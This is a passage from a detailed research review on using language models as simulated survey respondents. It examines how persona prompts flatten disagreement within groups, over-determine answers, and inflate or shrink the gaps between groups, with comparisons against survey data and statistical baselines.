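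Representativeness widens every real gap in the table. The modal rule removes all dissent. It widens the gap when the groups have different majorities and erases it when they have the same one, so it could explain both inflated and shrunken gaps. It also makes answers very sensitive to small differences near an even split, where real support of 51% and 49% would become 100% and 0%.

Models that have been through the later stages of training concentrate their answers heavily. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models (models with extra training to follow requests) on 100 Pew questions, which they answered as members of eight groups. Llama-3.3-70B put a probability above 0.999 on a single option in 88% of cases. It was good at identifying the majority opinion, so the problem was that it left out minority opinions. Its answers, and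 those of Gemma-3-27B, were further from the human distributions than random answers were. OLMo-2-7B, one of the smallest models in the study, came closest to the human distributions.

All five models were instruction-tuned, so these results can't show what the tuning contributed. Measuring that requires comparing the same model before and after tuning, which Jeoung and colleagues did on a small scale with Llama 2 70B. Across their ten questions, the average gap between the parties was about 1.6 points for the base model and 2.1 for the chat version, compared with 1.1 in reality. The base model already exaggerated the gap, and tuning seems to have widened it. But the effect varied by question, and on four of the ten the base model placed Democrats further from the Republican end than the chat version did.

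Suchecki and Florès cite more systematic comparisons. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores a model's responses, made the model's output much less varied than ordinary fine-tuning did. Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026) found that base models matched the distribution of Pew respondents' answers more closely than their tuned versions did.

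Developers also train chatbots to avoid inflammatory statements. Li and colleagues note that this can remove opinions that many real people hold, which would affect some groups more than others. A chatbot that won't express hostility to immigrants can't reproduce the full range of opinion among people who want fewer immigrants.

On this evidence, sharpening in the later stages of training is the best-supported cause of within-group flattening. The accuracy-optimization hypothesis is a reasonable explanation of why it happens, but it is incomplete because Liu and colleagues found that models don't simply answer with the mode of the distribution they state.

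### How strongly a persona fixes the answer

The most direct evidence is about the prompt, because researchers can change it and see what happens. In the fullest study, Suchecki and Florès simulated 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey. Each person's profile listed 31 attributes: country, nine personal facts (age, education, health and so on), and 21 ratings of personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions for every profile, one at a time and without seeing their earlier answers. The table compares how well the same attributes predict the people's answers and each model's answers.

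| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona, in human units | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance the persona leaves unexplained, in human units | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Share of the source's own variance explained ($R^2$) | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Correlation with the answer expected for the profile | 0.436 | 0.586 | 0.549 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.279 | 0.259 |

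The persona accounts for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Unexplained variation is less than a third of the human level in Gemini's answers and less than a fifth in GPT-5-mini's. Both models therefore show over-determination and within-group flattening. The flattening varies by question. On the question of whether children should learn obedience, persona-related variation in both models (about 1.22) exceeded the total variation among people. On the question about interest in politics, the persona made almost no difference in absolute terms, because Gemini chose "quite interested" for 80% of profiles and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of real respondents.

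Noise in people's answers makes them harder to predict, so some of the difference could be an artifact. Suchecki and Florès calculated that noise could explain the whole difference on the typical question only if it made up more than three-quarters of the variation among people, which is hard to believe of a professional survey.

Sensible guessing can't explain the result either. A model that always gave the exact average answer of people with the same profile would have an $R^2$ of 1, which looks extreme, but its explained variance in human units would be only 0.192, because the averages vary no more than that. Both models are far above this level. A model that always gave the most common answer could exceed it, but the two models also predict people's answers less well than sensible guessing would. A regression trained on human answers predicted the matched individuals with a correlation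 of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

When the expected human answer rises by one point from one profile to another, Gemini's answer rises by 1.15 points on average and GPT-5-mini's by 0.91. The models therefore don't mainly stretch real differences between people, contrary to what the representativeness account would suggest. The results vary widely between questions. Gemini doubled the human pattern for trust in other people, and GPT-5-mini shrank the one for political interest to a fifth. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that only about half of the persona-related variation in Gemini's answers, and two-fifths in GPT-5-mini's, follows the human pattern. The rest comes from attributes that affect people's answers less, or in a different way.

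The attributes that the models overuse tend to resemble the question. When the question was whether governments should reduce income differences, a person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 14% for people. The best predictor of people's answers was the country they lived in, which accounted for 32% of the predictable part across all the questions, but only 14% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5-mini. A statement about equality sounds more relevant to income differences than "Country: Poland" does, even though living in Poland may predict someone's answer better. People's answers to the 15 questions also varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, while the models' varied along only about five, so a few of a simulated person's answers predict the rest better than a real person's would.

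Running the same prompt several times doesn't restore the missing differences between individuals. Suchecki and Florès ran 1,000 of the personas through GPT-5-mini three times. The model gave the same answer all three times in 58% of cases, and the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people that a persona leaves unexplained. The model's deviations also came and went from one run to the next, whereas a real person who disagrees with most people like them will usually still disagree a week later.

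Suchecki and Florès then removed, for each question, the three attributes that had contributed most to GPT-5-mini's answers. The variance explained by the persona fell from 0.427 to 0.230 when they deleted the attributes' lines from the prompt, and to 0.219 when they kept the lines but wrote "not recorded" after each. The similar results show that the drop came from the lost information rather than the shorter prompt. This is good evidence that the cues in the prompt cause much of the over-determination.

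But removing the cues made the answers less varied. The share that went to the most popular option rose from 45% to 55%. The 28 remaining attributes explained more of the answers than before (0.230 compared with 0.184) because GPT-5-mini relied on them more once the strongest cues were gone. In an earlier test that removed only the top attribute, the second-strongest became the best predictor on 13 of the 15 questions. A shorter persona therefore weakens the link between profile and answer without producing the disagreement found among real people with that profile.

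The study's design limits what it can show about the cause. Suchecki and Florès always put the values last in the prompt, directly before the question, so position may explain some of the models' heavy reliance on them. All prompts were in English, which may have reduced the influence of country. The prompt told the models to play "a consumer", an odd role for questions about immigration and religion. They ran the repetition and removal experiments only on GPT-5-mini.

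### The wording of an identity

If answers depend this much on the cues in a prompt, two descriptions of the same group could lead a model to simulate that group differently. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for medical, salary or legal advice. The study signaled the user's race with a first name, a request rewritten in African American English, an earlier conversation, or an explicit statement. For each cue, it compared three models' answers with their answers to the same requests without any cue.

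The kind of cue used to signal race affected the answers more than which race it signaled. Changes in the answers correlated at only about 0.66 between different cues for Black users, but at 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of cue stayed the same. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of bias depended on the cue. Some cues led to more favorable answers for Black users than for White users, and others led to less favorable ones.

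These were requests for advice, where race shouldn't affect the answer, so it is mostly good news that Black and White users got very similar answers. Simulated opinions, by contrast, are supposed to differ between groups. The result still matters for simulation because it suggests that models don't have one fixed picture of Black Americans that every prompt draws on. Results from a single wording may therefore reflect that wording rather than the group.

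Lutz and colleagues did study simulated people. They described 15 combinations of race and gender in nine ways, combining three wordings with three framings. They stated the identity in ordinary words ("a Hispanic woman"), listed it like a form, or implied it with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They then told the model to be that person, asked it to think of such a person, or presented the identity as answers in an interview. The models wrote self-descriptions, and the researchers counted "marked" words, which appeared significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. For Black women these included "resilience" and "strength", and for Middle Eastern men "faith" and "hospitality".

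Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models. Wording sometimes had a very large effect. OLMo-2-32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when the prompt asked it to think of, say, a Hispanic woman, but none when the same identity came up in an interview.

It is less clear that names make a simulation more accurate. Lutz and colleagues had no self-descriptions by real people for comparison, and assumed that race and gender alone shouldn't make such texts easy to tell apart. Fewer marked words could therefore mean less stereotyping or just a weaker signal of identity. The survey results are slight evidence of a weaker signal, at least for OLMo-2-7B, the model that matched human opinion best. In the interview format, its average distance from human answers was 0.12 with an explicit identity and 0.14 with a name. Tonneau and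 colleagues also found that names barely separated Black from White users, while explicit statements separated them somewhat more. Models can misread a name, too. In one case, a surname common among Black Americans led to a description of a history enthusiast from Paris. The interview format has better support, since it reduced marked words and modestly improved the match with survey answers.

Developers often ask a model to expand a short profile into a full biography before the simulated person answers any questions, which probably adds to the distortion. The self-descriptions that Lutz and colleagues collected are the kind of text a model would add, and they emphasize heritage, resilience and gender identity. Once these words are in the prompt, they become cues, and GPT-5-mini relied most on cues that resembled the question. If a model describes a Black woman as committed to justice, that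 description in effect determines its answer to a later question about policing. Invented details can also shift the overall results. In the European study, both models' simulated people were, on average, more politically engaged, more concerned about the climate and more supportive of redistribution than the real respondents. A model with that tendency may write it into the biographies too. Suchecki and Florès avoided the problem by using only recorded survey answers in their personas, so that details the models invented couldn't make the answers look more predictable.

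Real details don't have this flaw, but adding more of them may not help much. Suchecki and Florès cite an analysis by Florès (2026) of digital twins built from up to 500 of a person's own earlier answers. The twins' accuracy was 0.757 with all 500 answers and 0.765 with demographics alone.

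## Minority views lost inside the group

If a persona fixes a model's answers too strongly, simulated people who share that persona will disagree too little. Early supporters of silicon sampling mostly checked averages, which wouldn't reveal this. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) also checked the spread of answers. They gave GPT-3.5 profiles of 7,530 participants in the 2016 or 2020 ANES, with details including party and ideology, and ran each profile 30 times. The model rated groups such as liberals, Muslims and the two parties on "feeling thermometers" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

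The simulated averages were all within one standard deviation (about 20 points) of the real ones. That is a lenient test, but the simulation also ranked the groups in nearly the right order. The simulated ratings varied much less than the real ones, though, especially ratings of racial and religious groups. Simulated ratings of the parties, liberals and conservatives were too uniform even among people of the same race and party, so the flattening occurred within groups.

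Flattening would mislead anyone who used such a simulation to plan a real survey. Bisbee and colleagues considered a survey meant to show that partisans' preference for their own party over the other one has grown since 2012. According to the ANES data, it would need 129 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. According to GPT-3.5's answers, 16 would be enough. The number needed is roughly proportional to

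$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{size of the increase}}\right)^2$$

The standard deviation was 31.4 points among real partisans and 16.1 among simulated ones, which alone cuts the number of respondents needed to detect the increase by a factor of 3.8. The increase was also larger in GPT-3.5's simulation, at 12.5 points instead of 7.8, which cuts the number by another factor of 2.6. A survey of 16 real people would usually miss the increase.

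Bisbee and colleagues ran 22 regressions to see how each attribute in the profile related to the ratings. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between the simulated and real data, and 32% of those (about 15% of the total) had the opposite sign. Flattening can't explain these errors, because removing the disagreement around a group's average doesn't change the average. GPT-3.5 also got some differences between groups wrong and generally tied the ratings too closely to party.

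### Variety in people's own words

Rating scales can miss variety within a group, since two people can choose the same number for different reasons. Wang and colleagues instead collected free-text answers from 3,200 Americans, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. They asked, among other things, what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, what the person thinks about immigration, and whether a message is toxic. For each identity and question, they compared 100 answers from members of the group with 100 from each of four models available in 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models.

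They measured variety in four ways. The first was the share of an answer's words and word pairs that were rare in the other answers. Two more used numerical representations of the texts to estimate how much they differed in meaning, and the last counted how many points of a five-point scale the answers covered. On nearly every measure, for nearly every group and model, the models' answers were less varied than people's. A set of 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points. When the question was about life as a nonbinary person, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant described using both "he" and "they".

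The five-point scale is the weakest of the four measures. Participants placed their own answers on it, whereas GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, so part of the difference could come from the rater. Spelling mistakes and personal writing habits may also make people's texts look more varied than their opinions are. Both problems should affect the measures of meaning less, and those measures also show flattening. One of the small models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on data without moralizing answers and was still too uniform, so safety training can't be the only cause.

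Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, helped but didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4 (the default is 1), GPT-4's wording became as varied as people's, but only because its answers were partly gibberish. The answers still fell short on the other three measures.

Wang and colleagues had more success when they only tried to collect a wide range of reactions to something, such as therapy chatbots, without representing any group. Short biographies written by crowd workers, with details such as a pet's name and a favorite meal, generally produced more varied reactions than race, gender or age did. But the test compared the models' answers only with one another, so it can't show whether their range resembles the range among people.

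### Subgroups with no dissenters

Li and colleagues measured lost dissent by counting how often the members of a subgroup were almost unanimous. They combined sex, race, education and religion into the 395 subgroups that appear in the 2020 ANES. GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 answered one question on abortion and one on unauthorized immigrants as a member of each subgroup. The researchers used the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options instead of sampling answers, so the temperature setting made no difference. The table shows the share of subgroups in which a single answer had more than 95% support.

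| | Abortion | Unauthorized immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | almost 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | almost 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | – |

On abortion, the two smaller models seem to be about as varied as people, but the human figures are misleadingly high because many subgroups are so small. The survey had about 6,475 respondents, or 16 per subgroup on average, and 76% of them were White, so many of the other subgroups must contain only one or two people. A subgroup of one is always unanimous, and two respondents chosen at random from the whole survey would give the same answer on abortion about a third of the time. When Li and colleagues weighted subgroups by their share of the population, the most common answer in a subgroup had only 56% support on abortion and 59% on immigration. The models' figures don't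 have this small-sample problem, so the real difference between models and people is larger than the table suggests.

On immigration, the persona seems to have had almost no effect on the models' answers. About 55% of real respondents chose to let unauthorized immigrants qualify for citizenship if they meet certain requirements. The models' answers matched the real ones about 55% of the time, as one would expect if the models chose that option for nearly everyone. This would leave out the 12% who wanted to treat unauthorized immigrants as felons and deport them, and the 17% who wanted to offer citizenship without penalties.

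On abortion, which views disappeared depended on how detailed the persona was. When the persona had up to three attributes, GPT-4 and Llama 405B mostly answered that a woman should always be able to choose. Once it also included religion, they mostly answered that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Li and colleagues suggest using this sensitivity to restore variety, by asking about many detailed subgroups and combining the answers. This makes a broad group such as women look less uniform, but the added variety is between subgroups, and the answers within each one are still nearly unanimous. It also made GPT-4 less accurate. Its answers for women matched real women's answers about 50% of the time when the persona gave only the sex, and about 35% of the time when the researchers combined the subgroups.

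### Newer models

Flattening isn't limited to older models such as GPT-4. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, on the World Values Survey. They built a profile with 14 demographic attributes for each of 2,012 respondents in Singapore and ran each profile 30 times. Eight of the 27 questions were about the effects of immigration, and the other 19 were about whether acts such as divorce or theft can ever be justified.

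The standard deviation of the simulated answers averaged 24% of the real one when the researchers asked a few questions at a time, and 23% when they put all the questions in one prompt. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so these percentages are not shares of variance. The published figures imply that the model kept only about a tenth of the human variance on the average question.

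On eight questions, every simulated person gave the same answer. Near-agreement is realistic for some of these questions, since few people think terrorism can be justified. But real respondents disagreed about benefits fraud, rating it 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The model may treat such questions as having a correct answer. Suchecki and Florès cite Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), who found almost no variation in GPT-3.5's repeated answers to several social science questions and called this the "correct answer" effect.

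The question on homosexuality kept the most variety, with 70% of the human standard deviation. Lam and colleagues take this as a sign that the model captures a live moral controversy in Singapore. That may be right, but they measured the spread over all simulated people, not within groups. The same result would appear if a persona's religion or age determined the answer, which would be over-determination. The eight unanimous questions are clearer evidence of flattening, because they show no disagreement within any group.

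In the European study, Suchecki and Florès found less extreme flattening. On average, the most popular option received about 46% of the simulated answers from each of Gemini and GPT-5-mini, compared with 30% of the real ones. The simulations sometimes left out a large minority almost entirely. About 20% of real respondents said they were "not at all interested" in politics, but only 0.1% of simulated ones did.

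### Opinions that fit together too neatly

Many people hold combinations of opinions that don't fit a party line, such as opposing abortion while wanting higher taxes on the rich. A simulation can lose these people even if it gets the answers to each separate question right. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) looked for this problem by comparing 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured "constraint", or how strongly a person's opinions depend on one another. One measure was the share of the variation in answers that lies along a single main dimension. That share would be high if everyone's opinions followed from being on the left or the right.

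Constraint was substantially higher among the simulated people than among real people, and it fell far more when Barrie and Cerina controlled for the traits in the persona. This suggests that demographics account for much more of the constraint in simulated opinions than in real ones. The simulated opinions also lacked the weaker patterns that cut across the main dimension, which fits Suchecki and Florès's finding that simulated answers vary along about half as many dimensions as real ones.

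Simulated survey responses can have a cleaner structure than human ones. Researchers usually welcome clear structure in survey data, so they can easily mistake this error for a sign of quality. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends counting it as a failure. The paper cites a study by Choi and colleagues (2026) in which simulated respondents exaggerated the link between believing misinformation and intending to share it.

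Simulated opinions can also be too weakly linked. In Singapore, Lam and colleagues found that moral opinions were linked slightly too closely, while opinions about immigration were not linked closely enough. Flattening is probably part of the reason. Almost every simulated person agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, and an answer that hardly varies can't be closely linked to anything else.

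### Groups that models portray as more uniform

Psychologists have found that people tend to see lower-status groups as more alike than higher-status ones. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 for the same bias. The model wrote texts of about 30 words on men and women from four racial or ethnic groups, in 13 formats ranging from biographies to horror stories, with 500 texts for each combination. The researchers measured how similar the texts in each set were. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04.

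These texts were written about the groups, not as answers from simulated members, so they are weak evidence about opinions. Much of the similarity could come from the subject matter. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice". A model that brings up race whenever a prompt names a minority will write similar stories about members of that minority, even if it could give them varied opinions on taxes.

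Some survey evidence suggests that models treat groups unequally. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two open models with US respondents to the World Values Survey on more than 70,000 answers. Adding a persona made little difference on most questions but disproportionately distorted answers on a few questions and for underrepresented subgroups. However, the models may have gotten a subgroup's average answer wrong rather than understated the disagreement within it. Wang and colleagues found flattening for nearly all of their 16 identities, which included White men and people without a disability. The evidence that models flatten groups in general is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they flatten minorities more.

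### How much variety any prediction loses

The best counter-evidence comes from Taiwan. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models each person's demographics and 28 of their answers to a 2024 election survey, then had the models predict 14 other answers. They compared the models with two ordinary statistical methods trained on about 960 people from the same survey. One, a random forest, combines many decision trees and used the same information about each person. The other, a logistic regression, used only demographics.

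| | Standard deviation as a share of the human one | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 47.6% |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 58.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.38 | 47.0% |

Two of the three language models kept more variety than the random forest, and all three kept more than the regression. Ku and colleagues conclude that some of the loss belongs to prediction in general, and they are right. Suppose that someone has to guess a person's answer $Y$ from a profile $X$, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error. The best guess is the average answer of people with that profile, $E[Y\mid X]$. The variance of real answers has two parts:

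$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big)+E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X])$ is the variance of the best guesses, and $E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)]$ is the average disagreement among people with the same profile. The guesses leave out that disagreement, so they vary less than real answers unless the profile determines every answer. In the earlier example of two groups at 60% and 40% support, the guesses have 4% of the variance of real answers.

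Low spread can therefore be a sign of good prediction. If the 14 attributes in the Singapore profiles explained 6% of the variance in people's answers, ideal guesses would have 24% of the human standard deviation ($\sqrt{0.06}\approx 0.24$), about the same as GPT-5.4's answers. But ideal guesses would also match the human average on every question, and GPT-5.4's averages were off by about 0.4 human standard deviations.

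The formula doesn't apply to a method that always picks each group's most common answer. Such a method can produce as much variance as real people if the groups have opposite majorities, but it produces none if they have the same one. The variance a random forest loses by picking the likeliest answer therefore depends on the questions, so 0.72 is not a general standard for other surveys.

The Taiwanese results are less reassuring about disagreement within groups than they first appear, because Ku and colleagues measured the spread of answers across all respondents. In the European study, Gemini's answers had 87% of the human variance, or about 93% of the standard deviation, which is a higher share than any model reached in Taiwan. But the total was that high because Gemini exaggerated the differences between personas, which made up for most of the missing disagreement among people with the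 same persona. On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more than people's did.

Besides the 28 earlier answers, the prompt in the Taiwan study gave the models the real distribution of answers in the population, which someone using models to replace a survey wouldn't have. Even so, when asked whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China, gpt-oss gave answers that varied 24% more than people's, as measured by the standard deviation. On average, the three language models predicted only 23% of the answers to this question correctly, compared with 56% for the random forest.

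Ku and colleagues also tested whether safety training narrows the range of answers by removing the models' tendency to refuse requests. The standard deviation of gpt-oss's answers rose from 0.85 to 0.90 times that of human answers, but the ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3. Training models to refuse some requests therefore doesn't consistently flatten their answers. The change leaves the rest of the later training in place, so the test doesn't contradict the evidence that later training makes models concentrate on fewer answers.

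The limits of prediction explain only part of the loss. Optimizing predictions for accuracy reduces their variety, but the models in the European study predicted individuals less accurately than a regression did. More importantly, a simulated sample should include the disagreement that best guesses leave out. Statistical methods can supply it by drawing answers at random from an estimated distribution.

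Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 language models with a method of this kind, a Gaussian copula, which learns how often people give each answer and how their answers go together, then generates artificial respondents. They scored each sample on how well it reproduced six features of a Lithuanian workplace survey, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between questions. The best language model scored 0.81, and the copula, which had learned only from other respondents, scored 0.82. The real answers of the people whose profiles the models had used scored 0.89. Each simulated person also used less of the answer scale, with a typical standard deviation of 0.79 points across all the questions, compared with 1.19 for a real person.

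Suchecki and Florès cite an even simpler comparison by Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), who measured how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one. All six language models they tested left real people without a close match. In the main analysis, the models did worse than a method that drew each answer separately from the survey's overall results and ignored who the person was. Both statistical methods need real survey answers, and the main attraction of silicon sampling is that it doesn't. But these methods show that simulated respondents can be more varied than the ones language models produce.

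## Differences between groups, inflated and shrunken

Simulated people agree too much with others in their group, but that alone doesn't determine whether the groups end up too far apart or too close together. Studies from 2026 report both. In July, Chen and colleagues found that simulated gaps between groups were typically two to four times as large as the real ones. In November, Wang, Shan and Ku found gaps about a fifth as large as the real ones. Both teams compared language models with established surveys, and both tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model alone can't explain the opposite results.

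### Gaps that are too large

Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The models answered each question for about 100 real respondents. The US profiles included political views and party. The international profiles gave only age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside.

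No model predicted individuals better than the demographic lookup table. On the US questions, the best model tied with the table at 58.9%, and a logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the models got 17.0% to 24.9% of single answers right, compared with 38.8% for the table. The table has an advantage because it comes from real answers to the same questions. Still, if the models relied heavily on demographics because their information about the groups was accurate, they should have come closer to the table's accuracy.

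The models relied heavily on demographics. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%.

The bank question is hard to explain as sensible guessing. Across seven political categories, from the most liberal to the most conservative, only 13% to 24% of real respondents have "a great deal" of confidence in banks. This is never the most common answer, because at least one of the other two must have 38% or more. A well-informed model that always gave the most common answer would therefore never choose "a great deal". Its answers could make politics look important only if the most common answer were "only some" in some categories and "hardly any" in others.

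Chen and colleagues then calculated how large a gap between the highest and lowest groups a marketing team would infer from the simulation. With single answers from Sonnet 4.6, the median inferred gap was 2.3 times the real one on the US questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. Across all models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 times on the US questions and from 2.0 to 4.7 times on the international ones.

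Sonnet also ranked the wrong group highest in 50% of the US cases and 72% of the international ones. A random guess would be wrong 50% of the time with two groups and 86% of the time with seven. In 28% of the international cases, Sonnet produced a gap of at least 25 points where the real one was at most 10, and for Haiku and Llama 70B this share reached 41%. On a question about whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone, the gap between education levels was less than 5 points in reality and 74 points in the simulation.

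Small samples probably account for some of this inflation. Suppose a perfect simulation drew answers at random from the real shares, with 14 simulated people in each of seven categories, and the real shares ran evenly from 13% to 24%. Its highest and lowest shares would differ by roughly 30 points on average, nearly three times the real 11 points. A perfect simulation could show about as much inflation as Sonnet did. The models' answers vary less than random draws do, so chance affects them less, but measuring how much of the typical two- to fourfold inflation is real would take a larger simulated sample. The extreme cases are less likely to be due to chance, which adds far too little to eta-squared to produce a score of 0.67.

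Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of simulation. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, they tested whether digital twins of the center's own panelists could answer new questionnaires in their place. The twins estimated overall opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal, according to one chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). Together these two errors amount to caricature, which is discouraging because a panelist's earlier answers should help a model predict where that person differs from the rest of the group.

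### Gaps that are too small

Wang, Shan and Ku also gave models real people's profiles and earlier answers, and used data from Pew's panel, but found the opposite. They ran 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download), with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on two US surveys. They used 1,000 respondents from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 from the International Social Survey Programme's (ISSP) 2023 US survey on national identity. They also ran GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Pew data. Each prompt contained eight earlier answers and a profile with up to 15 fields, including race, income and religion, but not party or political views.

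The two surveys contained 2,549 statistically reliable differences between groups of at least 5 points. A model counted as reproducing a difference if its own gap met the same standard and was in the same direction. The median open-weight model reproduced 42% of the differences in the Pew survey. Across both surveys, these models missed 55% of the differences, and about one in nine of those they showed were in the wrong direction. The median ratio of the simulated gap to the real one was 0.21 in each survey.

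Wang, Shan and Ku gave the same profiles and earlier answers to a logistic regression trained on other respondents. The regression reproduced about 80% of the differences in each survey and reversed none, with median ratios of 0.74 for Pew and 0.55 for the ISSP. So the prompts contained enough information to predict most group differences, at least for a method that has seen real answers to the same questions. Counting only gaps that were large in the survey probably made the real gaps look slightly too wide, but that can't plausibly explain simulated gaps a fifth of the real size.

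The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, than on their attitudes to the economy and government. The median model reproduced 76% of the 474 differences in circumstances in the Pew survey but only 22% of the 807 differences in attitudes. The table shows the share of real differences reproduced by the 11 models, pooled together, and by the regression.

| Groups divided by | Circumstances, models | Attitudes, models | Circumstances, regression | Attitudes, regression |
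|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 84% | 28% | 97% | 75% |
| Income | 83% | 42% | 99% | 83% |
| Race or ethnicity | 82% | 46% | 94% | 86% |
| Marital status | 71% | 27% | 89% | 80% |
| Age | 59% | 23% | 96% | 82% |
| Religious affiliation | 58% | 18% | 78% | 77% |
| Religious attendance | 30% | 20% | 71% | 80% |

Some of the errors would change a survey's findings. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing economic inequality shouldn't be a federal priority, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models rated atheists as more likely to say so.

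The smaller size of attitude gaps doesn't fully explain why they were harder to reproduce. Among differences of 20 points or more, the median model reproduced 92% of those in circumstances and 34% of those in attitudes. The split between circumstances and attitudes was exploratory, though. Wang, Shan and Ku got the idea from comparisons by race, so the row for race isn't an independent test of it.

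### Whose profile the answer follows

Wang, Shan and Ku used the regrouping test to find the source of the simulated differences. The test pairs each person's earlier answers with another respondent's profile. The median model's predictions reproduced 36% of the real differences in the Pew survey and 25% in the ISSP when grouped by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% in both when grouped by people's actual characteristics. For example, people in the Pew survey with household incomes of at least \$100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than those earning \$30,000 to \$50,000. The median model predicted a difference of 51 points between people whose prompts gave these incomes, but only 2 points between people who actually had them.

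The test is unusual because it pairs a profile with a different person's earlier answers, which may contradict it. The regression also followed the false profiles to some extent, but it drew more on the earlier answers than the models did. It reproduced 27% of the differences between groups defined by respondents' actual characteristics in the Pew survey and 15% in the ISSP. The evidence that models make too little use of an individual's answers is therefore good for Pew but much weaker for the ISSP, where the regression did little better than the median model.

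These models followed demographic labels but still made most gaps between groups too small, so following the labels does not necessarily lead a model to exaggerate group differences.

### A rival that ignores the group

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Their answers were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

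The models were also less accurate than a method that gives every group the survey's average answer. This sounds like proof that they know nothing about groups, but a model can lose to the average in several ways. Let $p_g$ be the real share of a group that supports some policy and $\bar p$ the share of the whole population. Suppose that a model's estimate is

$$m_g=\bar p+b+r\,(p_g-\bar p)$$

where $b$ is the model's error on the topline and $r$ is its gap-inflation factor. The estimate for the group is then off by

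$$m_g-p_g=b+(r-1)(p_g-\bar p)$$

while the average is off by $\bar p-p_g$. In the example with support at 60% and 40%, the average misses each group by 10 points. A model that estimated 75% and 55% would get the gap exactly right and still lose, because it misses each group by 15 points. If the topline is right ($b=0$), the model loses only when $r$ is above 2 or below 0, meaning that it more than doubles the gap or reverses it. A model that merely shrinks the gap would beat the average. Ratto's result therefore points to topline errors, severe inflation or reversals, and shrinkage alone can't explain it.

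When Wang, Shan and Ku's models had only the earlier answers, 22 to 51 percent of the answers in their whole-sample estimates would have had to change to match the real distributions. Adding the profile lowered that share by less than a percentage point for the median model.

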